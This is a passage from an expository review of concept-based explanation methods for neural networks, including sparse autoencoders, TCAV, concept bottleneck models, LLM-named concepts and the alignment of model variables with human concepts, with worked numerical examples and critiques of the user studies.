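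The original version of this masking pads each segment with the average of its neighbouring visible pixels. Around an accurately outlined tyre, the padding could create a uniform area that hides the tyre's shape. HU-MCD therefore applies the mask only after the first layer, so the network also processes a narrow band around the tyre. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it slightly, because otherwise a background segment could reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

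The researchers tested HU-MCD on ten classes with 41 people, using the same matching task as the ConEx study.

| | ACE | MCD | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 42.9% | 31.2% | 70.2% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 45.7% | 50.3% | 67.1% |
| Concepts that people recognised and described uniquely | 37.8% | 38.4% | 61.0% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
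| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

HU-MCD did best on every measure, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant. MCD's matching score was not far above the 20% expected from a single random guess. People recognised half of MCD's concepts but often gave several of them the same description.

ACE scored 42.9% in this study and 58.5% in the ConEx study, so the result depends heavily on the participants, classes and settings. The similar scores of HU-MCD and ConEx therefore do not show that the two methods are about equally understandable. This study also compared only complete methods, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from SAM and how much from the masking.

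The researchers also tested faithfulness on 500 photographs. When they hid concepts in order of importance, the classifier's accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. When they instead started with the image hidden and revealed the concepts, HU-MCD's lead over MCD was smaller, and ACE did hardly better than a random order. For the tailed frog, HU-MCD found a concept made up of human hands, which could help a developer notice a false clue in the training photographs.

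Vielhaben and colleagues had warned against this kind of improvement. They argue that a method that favours concepts people recognise may make the model seem more interpretable than it is. SAM learned from outlines drawn by people, so HU-MCD inherits a human view of how an image divides into parts.

The completeness score gives some protection because it shows how much lies outside the concepts. In one example, HU-MCD's concepts score 0.66, so about a third of the squared weight is unexplained. But a cue that runs through the whole image, like the high frequencies in the fake faces, is present in every segment. Its activations could become part of concepts that look like "eye" or "hair", and the completeness score would still be high.

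### Sparse autoencoders

Dividing the input into parts is less helpful for language models, because one word can matter for many reasons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in an argument with the premises that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. A high score for this word does not show whether the model used the name, the person or the word's place in the argument.

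The model's individual neurons are not much better, since each may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that FaCT uses for images, to separate the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations x into a longer list f, mostly zeros, and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

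$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function σ turns negative values into zeros. Each column of W_dec is a direction that represents one entry in a learned dictionary, and f states how strongly each entry is active. In its usual form, training minimises

$$L = |x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few dictionary entries. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Other versions omit the activity penalty and keep only the largest values. For a language model with 2,304 activations in a layer, the dictionary might have 73,728 entries, with about 80 to 320 active at a time.

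### Are the dictionary's entries basic units?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain each of the model's true concepts as a single, indivisible entry.

Their argument starts with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A larger one could have nine entries, one for each combination, and describe it with the single entry "blue square".

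The loss is lower when the dictionary has entries for combinations of concepts. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, and a blue square activates each with strength 1, then using both entries adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single entry in the diagonal direction reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, although its entries are less basic.

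Leask and colleagues tested dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 entries on the language model GPT-2 Small. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some of these entries made the reconstruction more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar.

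They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary to see whether the entries could be divided. The second autoencoder described each entry with about four of 2,304 smaller pieces. The entry for Albert Einstein split into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

To check whether the pieces made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an entry's pieces and asked it to pick the entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, the pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the entries' directions, and some pieces were odd, such as "Californian cities" for the Android operating system. The experiment shows that many entries have smaller pieces, but these need not be basic either.

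Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An auditor might want one entry for all medical text, while a doctor might want one for each disease.

### What the tests of 2026 found

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right concepts when these are known in advance. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred much more often than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each input, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common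 directions and missed the rare ones.

When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none. The failure therefore depends on the type of autoencoder and the data. The artificial task may also be harder than the real one, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions (about 0.1 on average) than in 2,304 (about 0.02). But the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right concepts.

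Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with restricted ones. One version fixed the entries' directions at random values, another kept them close to their random starting values, and a third fixed the part that determines when each entry is active. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones on automatic tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on changing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

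Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are too easy, and the comparison is better evidence for that than for the claim that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. The restricted versions could still learn a great deal. In the second version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction. A version with fixed directions can learn when to activate each entry, and the interpretability test measures only that.

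Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found another weakness in the usual tests, which give every entry equal weight. In a typical dictionary with thousands of entries, the ten that are active most often account for 7.8% of total activity, and in some dictionaries for over 30%. The entries with the largest share of activity were harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others. An average over all entries can hide this, because thousands of clear but rarely used entries outweigh a few confusing ones that appear in almost every explanation.

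An entry can account for a large share of the activity without affecting the model's answer, since later layers may not use it. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that passing their criteria is not enough to explain causes. For now, it seems sensible to treat the entries as candidate concepts, and to test the important ones by changing them and measuring whether the model's output changes as expected.

### Naming as a separate source of error

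A method can find a real pattern and still give it the wrong name. Sparse autoencoders have too many entries for people to name, so developers usually show a language model the texts that activate an entry most and ask it what the texts have in common. Poché and colleagues warn that the answer depends strongly on the instructions. In their example, the first ten names included "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A reader cannot tell from these names whether the method found the same concept three times or three different concepts that need better descriptions.

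A concept may make no sense because of a problem with the model, the method that found the concept, or the name it was given. Poché and colleagues say there is no good way to tell which. Asking several people or language models to name the same examples would help check the name. If they agree on a better one, the original name was the problem, but if they all disagree, the pattern itself is probably unclear, because of either the model or the method.

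Testing a name on a random sample of new text can also fail to reveal its flaws. Zhang and Wang imagine an entry that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on 0.01% of tokens. If the examples used for naming happen to be about Socrates, a language model will name the entry "mentions of Socrates". A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none that activate the entry. The name would then correctly predict no activity throughout the sample, but so would almost any other name. A useful test has to include enough tokens that activate the entry, chosen separately from the examples used for naming.

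### What does agreement with a fluent description prove?

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to name concepts and explain their role in a prediction. An existing method first finds the five channels of the VGG16 image classifier that contributed most to the prediction. For each channel, GPT-4o receives images that strongly activate the channel, with the responsible areas highlighted, and describes what they have in common. It then receives the original image, the highlighted area and the classifier's prediction, and explains how the concept relates to that prediction. Finally, it combines the five explanations into a summary.

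VGG16 labelled a photograph of a lizard "American chameleon" with 86% confidence. GPT-4o named the most important concept "lizards". It named the fifth most important "circular holes or openings", because the example images for that concept showed cassette reels and birdhouse entrances. In the photograph, the channel for this fifth concept responded to the lizard's eye. GPT-4o explained that the eye is round with a clear edge and, as part of the animal, helps to identify the species.

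To evaluate the descriptions, 21 volunteers answered questions about eight images with five concepts each. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

| Statement | All concepts | Most important concept |
|---|---|---|
| The concept describes a common pattern in the example images | 78% | 94% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas in the original image | 61% | 85% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 92% |
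| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 92% |

Far fewer volunteers, 52% to 58%, agreed that the descriptions of the other four concepts identified the highlighted areas. Most volunteers agreed that the final summaries added no new information (83%) and found them helpful (75%), but only 33% found them more helpful than the separate descriptions.

These answers are reasonable evidence that most of the names fit the example images, but much weaker evidence that the explanations are true of the classifier. The volunteers saw the description, the images and the prediction, but not what the classifier would have done without the concept, so they could have agreed just as often with a false explanation that sounded plausible.

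Kůr and colleagues report that 92% of those who agreed with the first three statements also found the explanation useful. But people who have accepted that a description fits the images and sounds reasonable will probably also call it useful. Showing volunteers deliberately wrong explanations, such as the description of a different channel, would test how readily they agree. If they accepted those too, their agreement would mean little.

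Instructing GPT-4o to look for a connection the classifier may have learned, even when a concept is not in the image, makes plausible but false explanations more likely. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, one important channel responded to French fries, although its example images showed wooden sticks and matches. GPT-4o's explanation was that fries are long and parallel like the sticks, and that they support the prediction because people often eat them with cheeseburgers.

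That may be right, but the explanation comes from what GPT-4o learned about food, and the classifier may not have learned the same association. Two further tests could check it. If the channel responds to long parallel objects, it should also respond to new pictures of pencils or pipes, and much less to potatoes that are not cut into strips. If the fries support the prediction, switching off the channel should lower the score for "cheeseburger", and lower it more for burgers with fries than for burgers without them.

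## Should a representation be built automatically or tailored to its users?

A program can build the units of an explanation without consulting its readers. SLIC divides a photograph by colour and position, quartiles divide a column of measurements, and GPT-4o can name what a network's channels respond to. Alternatively, readers can help choose the units. A radiologist could outline the regions she considers relevant on a scan, or list the signs she looks for and have the explainer score those.

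Automatic units save a great deal of labour, and researchers need them to test an explainer on thousands of images. If outlining the meaningful parts of one photograph takes two minutes, outlining all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set takes about 1,700 hours. SLIC needs no human time, and with fixed settings it always divides the same photograph the same way. Two radiologists would draw different outlines, so a difference between the explanations built from them might come from the outlines and not from the model.

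Tailored units can match the reader's vocabulary and question, which automatic units often fail to do. But the outlines a radiologist draws on one scan can't be reused on the next, and her list of signs may mean nothing to the patient.

### How Sokol and Flach changed their argument

In 2020, Sokol and Flach wrote that a design with users in the loop "cannot be automated and scaled", and they considered automatic construction the more important research direction. They also defended developers who use generic units, arguing that a good representation depends on the user, the application and sometimes the individual input. Tailoring representations in large numbers is therefore impractical unless the developer knows where people will use the explainer.

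By 2024, Sokol and Flach wrote only that such a design "may be difficult to automate and scale". They also used the same premise, that a good representation depends on the user and the application, to argue that asking the user is easy to justify. They still concentrated on automatic construction and thought large-scale tailoring impractical without a concrete use, but they planned to study designs that involve users.

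Both papers warn that computer-generated units may be counterproductive. The 2020 paper says this can happen when people rely on the units without understanding how they behave, and the 2024 paper says it can happen when developers do not explain that behaviour to readers. The 2024 requirement is harder to meet, because a developer may know that LIME fills hidden segments with their mean colour, but the doctor who reads the explanation probably does not.

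Neither paper tests tailored units with users. The effort tailoring takes also depends on how often people have to do the work. Outlining every scan takes a lot of work, but a profession can agree on a list of signs once, and a program can then look for them in every scan.

### Defining a concept by examples

A user can collect pictures of striped things and use TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to measure how much stripes matter to a zebra classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The pictures need not come from the model's training data, and the model need not be retrained. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept with an image search engine.

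TCAV passes the concept's pictures and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the boundary between them and points towards the concept's pictures. For an image x from class k, TCAV then calculates the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

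where f(x) is the list of activations in that layer and h_k is the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. S is the rate at which the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and v for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph of a zebra is (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −1), S is −0.2, and the same movement lowers the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

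$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in class } k}.$$

A score of 0.9 therefore means that the concept has a positive effect on 90% of the images, but the effect may be tiny in all of them. Kim and colleagues mention that a different score could account for the size of S.

Even a random collection of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues test for meaningless ones. They repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

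With 500 runs, however, even a small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is significantly different from 0.5. The test also varies the random pictures but not the user's own, so it cannot show whether another person's pictures of stripes would give the same result. The choice of pictures can matter a great deal. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, perhaps because the pictures of chief executives showed suits and ties.

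TCAV's developers checked it against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong to varying degrees. They then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the caption or the picture. TCAV's scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of the same networks correctly identified whether the caption or the picture was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These people saw no TCAV results, so the experiment does not show that TCAV is easier to understand than heatmaps.

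Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1. TCAV can reveal such a disagreement but does not give the doctor a way to correct it.

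### Choosing the concepts a model must use

A concept bottleneck model does let a user make corrections. It first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

In a concept bottleneck model, g turns the input x into concept scores, and f turns those scores into an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist grading arthritis in a knee. If the model has mistaken an artefact on the X-ray for a bone spur, she can change the bone spur score and see the new grade.

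In an invented version with two concepts, the grade is 0.4 times the score for bone spurs plus 0.6 times the score for narrowing of the joint. The model scores spurs at 2 and narrowing at 1, so the grade is 1.4. When the radiologist changes the spur score to 0, the grade falls to 0.6, so she also learns that the supposed spurs had added exactly 0.8 to it. She doesn't learn what removing real spurs would do to the disease, because she changed only the model's score.

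Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 sets of knee data, with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the models in three ways. The independent version trains f on the correct concept labels, while the sequential version trains f on the scores that g predicts. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise

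$$L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j},$$

where each L measures an error and λ determines how much the concept labels count. The table compares these versions with a standard model trained without concept labels. The knee grades range from 0 to 3.

| | Standard | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee grade: root mean square error | 0.441 | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
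| Birds: share of species wrong | 17.5% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 19.9% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy in identifying birds but not in grading knees. This may be because radiologists use the ten clinical concepts to assign the grade, whereas the 112 bird attributes may omit a feature that distinguishes two similar species.

Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting bird concepts also helped, but it took several corrections to make a large difference. A program, not a user, made the corrections by replacing the model's scores with the correct labels. For birds, this assumed that experts never misidentify a feature and that all birds of a species look alike. Koh and colleagues say that careful studies with people are needed to show whether a radiologist and the model together do better than either alone.

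The effect of corrections also depends on how the model was trained. When Koh and colleagues gave the knee concepts too little weight in the joint version, replacing the model's concept scores with correct ones slightly increased the error. The model had learned scores that matched the named concepts less closely, so its second stage predicted less accurately from the correct values.

Labelling takes a lot of work. The bird data contain 112 labels for each of 11,788 photographs, or 1.3 million in total, and the knee data contain about 360,000. Koh and colleagues point out that doctors may be able to add labels with little extra effort to images they have to examine anyway. On the knee data, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training examples to match the standard model. Once trained, the model predicts the concepts itself, so further explanations need no more labels.

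Named concepts can also make a model more robust. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard model got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in several species, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training and the model was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect every list of concepts to have this effect.

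A developer can also keep the standard model and look for the concepts in its activations afterwards. For birds, this gave an average concept error of 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If the developer is free to train a new model, training it with a profession's concepts therefore works better than looking for them later.

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020) presents a method that lets users specify the concepts from which a model predicts. The method identified concepts correctly 71% of the time on a dataset of Yelp reviews and 78% on a dataset called Psych, 10 and 13 percentage points better than the next-best concept-based method. But models that weren't restricted to concepts made better final predictions than all the concept-based ones. The concepts were also wrong often enough that users could misunderstand the model.

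### Merging, splitting and renaming units

Users can also edit units that a program has made. Sokol and Flach suggest merging an image's background superpixels into one unit, even if they do not touch. Merging them can change which part of the image seems most important.

Suppose a classifier's score for "wolf" rises by 0.3 if the animal's head is visible and by 0.6 if any of six patches of snow is visible. The head's Shapley value is 0.3 and each patch's is 0.1, so the head ranks first. If the user merges the six patches into one "snow" unit, that unit gets 0.6 and ranks first instead. Merging is even more useful with a method that hides one unit at a time. Each patch then gets zero, because the other five are still visible when it is hidden, while the merged unit gets 0.6.

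Splitting a unit is useful when a user has seen its score and wants to know more, such as whether the ears or the muzzle made the head important. SAM's nested outlines let the user pick such a part instead of drawing it.

Renaming a unit doesn't change any scores, so the program cannot detect a wrong name. If a user renames a patch "snow" although it also contains a white paw, other readers will attribute the paw's effect to the snow.

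Some programs, such as *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), let users change how much a concept counts. *InterVLS* matches regions of images with text labels and trains a linear surrogate to predict an image classifier's output from the concepts present. If the classifier often misses television monitors because it ignores the stands under them, a user can raise the influence of "television stand" without writing any code. The program then retrains the surrogate and shows its new performance.

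The retraining changes only the surrogate, so the original classifier will keep missing monitors unless the surrogate replaces it. The edit could also cause new mistakes. Huang and colleagues warn that a model that gives too much weight to a buffet may detect a dining table where there is none. Giving too much weight to stands could likewise lead a model to detect monitors that aren't there.

### One photograph for a novice and an expert

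A representation that suits one user of a program may not suit another. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) collected feedback on mock-ups of explanations for Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers chose Merlin partly because its users differ in how much they know about birds and about AI.

This invented example shows why one list of bird parts may not be enough for such a varied group. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a male downy woodpecker. The hairy woodpecker looks very similar but has a longer bill, and its white outer tail feathers usually lack the downy's dark bars. The table shows how much each part of the bird contributes to the classifier's score for three species.

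| Part | Downy woodpecker | Hairy woodpecker | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white wings | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Red patch on the head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Short bill | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bars on the outer tail feathers | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

A novice may want to know why the bird is not a robin. Subtracting the robin's scores from the downy's gives 3.0 for the wings, 1.0 for the red patch, 1.0 for the bill and 0.5 for the tail. Combining the red patch and bill into "head" leaves "wings" (3.0), "head" (2.0) and "tail" (0.5), which may be enough for the novice and which anyone can find in the photograph.

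An expert probably wants to know why it is not a hairy woodpecker. The wings and the red patch now contribute nothing, because both species have them. The bill contributes 2.0 and the bars on the tail feathers 1.0. With the novice's units, the expert would see "head" (2.0) and "tail" (1.0), which is correct but doesn't show whether the classifier used the bill or the red patch, so the expert needs the head split into smaller parts. A novice might not know where to look for the outer tail feathers.

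The two explanations differ in both the comparison and the level of detail. An app could let users choose the comparison and open a unit such as "head" for more detail. It would work without an estimate of each user's expertise, and novices could keep using it as they got better at identifying birds.

Tanaka and Taylor's finding about experts supports this approach, but it does not show which parts of a bird an expert wants named in an explanation.

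### When a program proposes and a language model filters

A program and its users can also choose concepts together. Koh and colleagues mention a 2015 project by Cheng and Bernstein in which a program chose pairs of examples and crowdworkers described how the two differed. The descriptions became concepts for tasks with no standard list, such as recognising who painted a picture or telling honest reviews from deceptive ones.

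Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, leave both proposing and filtering to programs. Their method, PCBM-ReD, turns an existing image model into a concept bottleneck model. It starts from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and proceeds as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in CLIP's image vectors.
2. One language model describes the 20 images that activate each pattern most, and another suggests ten phrases for what they have in common.
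3. The second language model rates each phrase from 1 to 10. PCBM-ReD keeps those rated above 6.
4. A selection program repeatedly adds the phrase that most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors.
5. PCBM-ReD rewrites each image vector as a weighted sum of phrase vectors, discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the sum.

If c_j is CLIP's vector for phrase j and w_j its weight in an image, the image vector is

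$$I = \sum_j w_j c_j + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the discarded remainder. The weights serve as the concept scores.

PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy on 11 image datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's original vectors. LaBo, an earlier method that asks a language model for concepts without showing it any images, reached 85.7%.

The small loss of accuracy is less impressive given how many concepts the method uses. Gong and colleagues started their search for the best number of phrases per image at 650. Their version of CLIP has vectors of 768 numbers, so 650 independent phrases could reproduce most of the information in a vector even if they described the images badly. In a smaller test, accuracy hardly improved beyond 300 concepts, and the phrases from images did better than a general list of common words, so they are of some use. But 300 concepts are still far more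 than a person can check, and an explanation shows only the three phrases that contribute most.

Using a language model as the filter saves many hours of manual checking. The autoencoder has four times as many entries as the image vector has numbers, so ten suggestions per entry could produce about 30,000 phrases for each collection. At five seconds per phrase, a person would need more than 40 hours to check them all, but only 25 minutes to check the final 300.

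A language model may not choose the words an expert would. For pictures of skin, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" was among the top three concepts both for a cancer and for ordinary moles. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general language models may not describe skin tumours precisely. For a passion flower, one of the top concepts was the "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus". This is too technical for most readers, and it gives away the answer by including the flower's scientific name, *Passiflora*.

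### What the PCBM-ReD user study measured

Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations of correct predictions on five collections of everyday images. Each volunteer rated ten explanations from two of three methods: PCBM-ReD, PCBM-ReD without the filter, and LaBo. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visible features, whether they described the image faithfully, and whether they had a clear causal relationship with the prediction.

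The full version of PCBM-ReD did best on all three questions, and the differences between the methods were statistically significant. It did worse than LaBo on food, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of describing a dish by its appearance without naming it. LaBo can use typical ingredients and cooking methods instead.

The study is good evidence that looking at images and filtering the phrases produces concepts that people can see. One explanation in the survey described a foxglove as "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which nobody can check in a photograph. But as in the study of GPT-4o's descriptions, the volunteers could judge only whether a concept seemed a sensible reason for the prediction. They also rated faithfulness to the image rather than to the model.

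The language model used as a filter is instructed to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds, so if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, the filter may reject "snow". The remaining phrases could still reproduce part of the snow's effect, because there are hundreds of them and their vectors overlap. The explanation might then mention grey fur while the classifier still relied partly on snow, and volunteers would probably rate it highly.

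A user could reduce this risk by also checking the rejected phrases. The program could add each rejected phrase back in turn and list those with the largest weights. If "snow" were near the top, the user would know that the filter had removed something the model might be using.

### Do people choose units that confirm what they expect?

A user can make the same mistake as this filter. Suppose a wolf classifier scores a photograph 0.9, and the score falls to 0.1 when the whole image is hidden. A user who expects the classifier to rely on the animal defines only two units, "head" and "body", so the background stays visible in every altered copy. The explanation assigns 0.06 to the head and 0.04 to the body. The head ranks first, as the user expected, but the two units account for only 0.1 of the 0.8 difference.

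Adding a third unit called "everything else" reveals the problem, because that unit gets the remaining 0.7. An explainer can always add such a unit to a list of regions. Adding one to a list of named concepts is harder, since nobody can hide every property that is not on the list.

Testing tailored concepts can reveal associations that people did not expect. In the study of eye disease, the researchers tested aneurysms for grade 1 even though this sign should not have mattered much for that grade, and it scored higher than doctors would expect. Kim and colleagues likewise found that "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron" in a widely used image classifier. Users who test some concepts that ought to be irrelevant may therefore find something unexpected, but TCAV cannot find a bias that nobody thinks to test for.

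Users can also compare several representations of one prediction. For the wolf photograph, a user could view their own units next to automatic superpixels, which also cover the background. If the snow superpixels accounted for 0.5 and the tree superpixels for 0.2, the user would see that most of the 0.7 came from the snow. Automatic units are useful here, even if people find them harder to read, because they do not depend on what the user expected.

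Agreement between two representations is weaker evidence if they share a removal rule. For example, if both fill hidden parts with their mean colour, both explanations may omit the snow even if it affects the prediction. When two representations disagree, testing the disputed part directly is better than choosing the explanation that looks more sensible. The user could replace the snow with grass and see whether the classifier still predicts "wolf".

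Comparing representations also lets a developer pick an explanation that hides a fault, as with the age ranges chosen to make age look unimportant. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the representations before seeing any results and then reporting the results for all of them.

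## Does a concept's name mean the same to the model and to the person?

An explanation can mislead its readers even when it uses the concepts they asked for, because a concept's score may respond to something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a classifier uses a score labelled "has wings" to decide whether a photograph shows a bird. Most of the winged things in its training photographs were flying, so blue sky also raises the score. Visible wings add 0.5, and blue sky adds another 0.5.

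| Photograph | "Has wings" score |
|---|---|
| Gull in flight | 1.0 |
| Hen in a barn | 0.5 |
| Hot-air balloon in a blue sky | 0.5 |
| Cow in a barn | 0 |

People who read "bird, because it has wings" next to the gull will probably accept the explanation. They will also expect the gull to keep its score in front of a grey cliff, where it would get only 0.5. They have no reason to suspect that the score is the same for a hen and a hot-air balloon.

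"Has wings" meets the earlier criteria for a meaningful concept because people can see wings and agree on the word. But it lacks alignment, the match between what a concept variable encodes in the model and what its name means to a person.

### The name-transfer game

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes when a person can safely use one of their own words for a model's variable. It starts with the factors that produce a photograph, such as whether an animal in it has wings and what colour the sky is. The model turns the photograph into its own variables, and a person turns the same photograph into concepts they have names for.

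In the name-transfer game, the person gets a knob for each factor and watches the model's variables. If only the "wings" knob moves a variable, and does so predictably, the person can call that variable "wings". In the bird example, the sky knob moves the variable as much as the wings knob does, so neither name fits.

The formal definition requires each interpretable variable to have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

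where M_j is the variable, G_π(j) is the single factor it encodes, N_j is random noise unrelated to the factors, and μ_j is the rule that connects them. Alignment then has two conditions:

- As long as the variable's own factor stays fixed, changing any other factor leaves the variable unchanged.
- When the factor increases, the variable on average always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which researchers often treat as a sign of interpretability. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables encodes at most one factor.

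A disentangled variable may still encode its factor in a way nobody can follow, which the second condition rules out. For example, a variable that depends only on wingspan is perfectly disentangled, but it could take the value 0.2 at 20 cm, 0.9 at 50 cm, 0.3 at 100 cm and 0.8 at 200 cm. A reader who sees that it has risen cannot tell whether the wings are longer or shorter.

### Concepts that occur together

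The definition allows factors to be correlated, because the person can still change one without changing the other. In real data, correlated factors rarely vary separately. If 990 of 1,000 photographs show either both wings and blue sky or neither, a variable that detects only blue sky will match the label "has wings" 99% of the time. Only the other ten photographs, such as the hen in the barn, can reveal the mistake, so someone has to find or make more like them.

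Some concepts go together because one causes the other. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal whose colour changes with its temperature. Changing the metal's temperature should then change the model's variables for both temperature and colour. But if a user changes the model's temperature variable directly, its colour variable may stay the same, because the model may not link the two. A user who corrects one score in a concept bottleneck model can therefore end up with a combination of scores that could never occur in reality.

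Concepts can also be mixed without harm. A person may describe an object's position by how far right and how far up it is, while the model uses a distance and an angle. Neither of the model's variables matches one of the person's, but the two together encode position and nothing else. Marconato and colleagues therefore let people name such variables as a block, as long as they can follow how the block changes. Putting "nose shape" and "sky colour" in one block would make the changes very difficult to follow.

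### What the account assumes about people

Marconato and colleagues assume that people understand their own concepts by definition. These concepts need not be the factors that produced the image. A colour-blind person lacks a distinction that affects the image, and most people judge an apple by its redness without knowing the biology of ripening. Concepts also differ between people. "Intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient, so a variable can be aligned with the doctor's concepts but not the patient's.

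The simplest version of the account also assumes that the person's concepts can change independently of one another. The more general versions drop this assumption but still require the person to anticipate how the model's variables will change. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that this ability depends on the person's knowledge and mental limits, and that they have no precise definition of it.

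The assumption that people understand their own concepts seems too strong. When people named ACE's concepts, some wrote "person" and others "face" for the same pictures, and the same person might well choose a different name on another day. Marconato and colleagues do allow for approximate alignment, because people manage to communicate without agreeing exactly on what words mean. They also accept that perfect alignment would not help a reader who is inattentive or overloaded with information.

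Measuring alignment is difficult too. One method fits a linear formula that predicts each factor from the model's variables, then checks whether each variable helps predict only one factor. This misses variables that have a nonlinear relationship with their factor. According to Marconato and colleagues, no existing measure suits human concepts that depend on each other. Any measure also requires labels that reflect the user's own concepts, which a general dataset may not provide.

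### How a class can hide in the decimals

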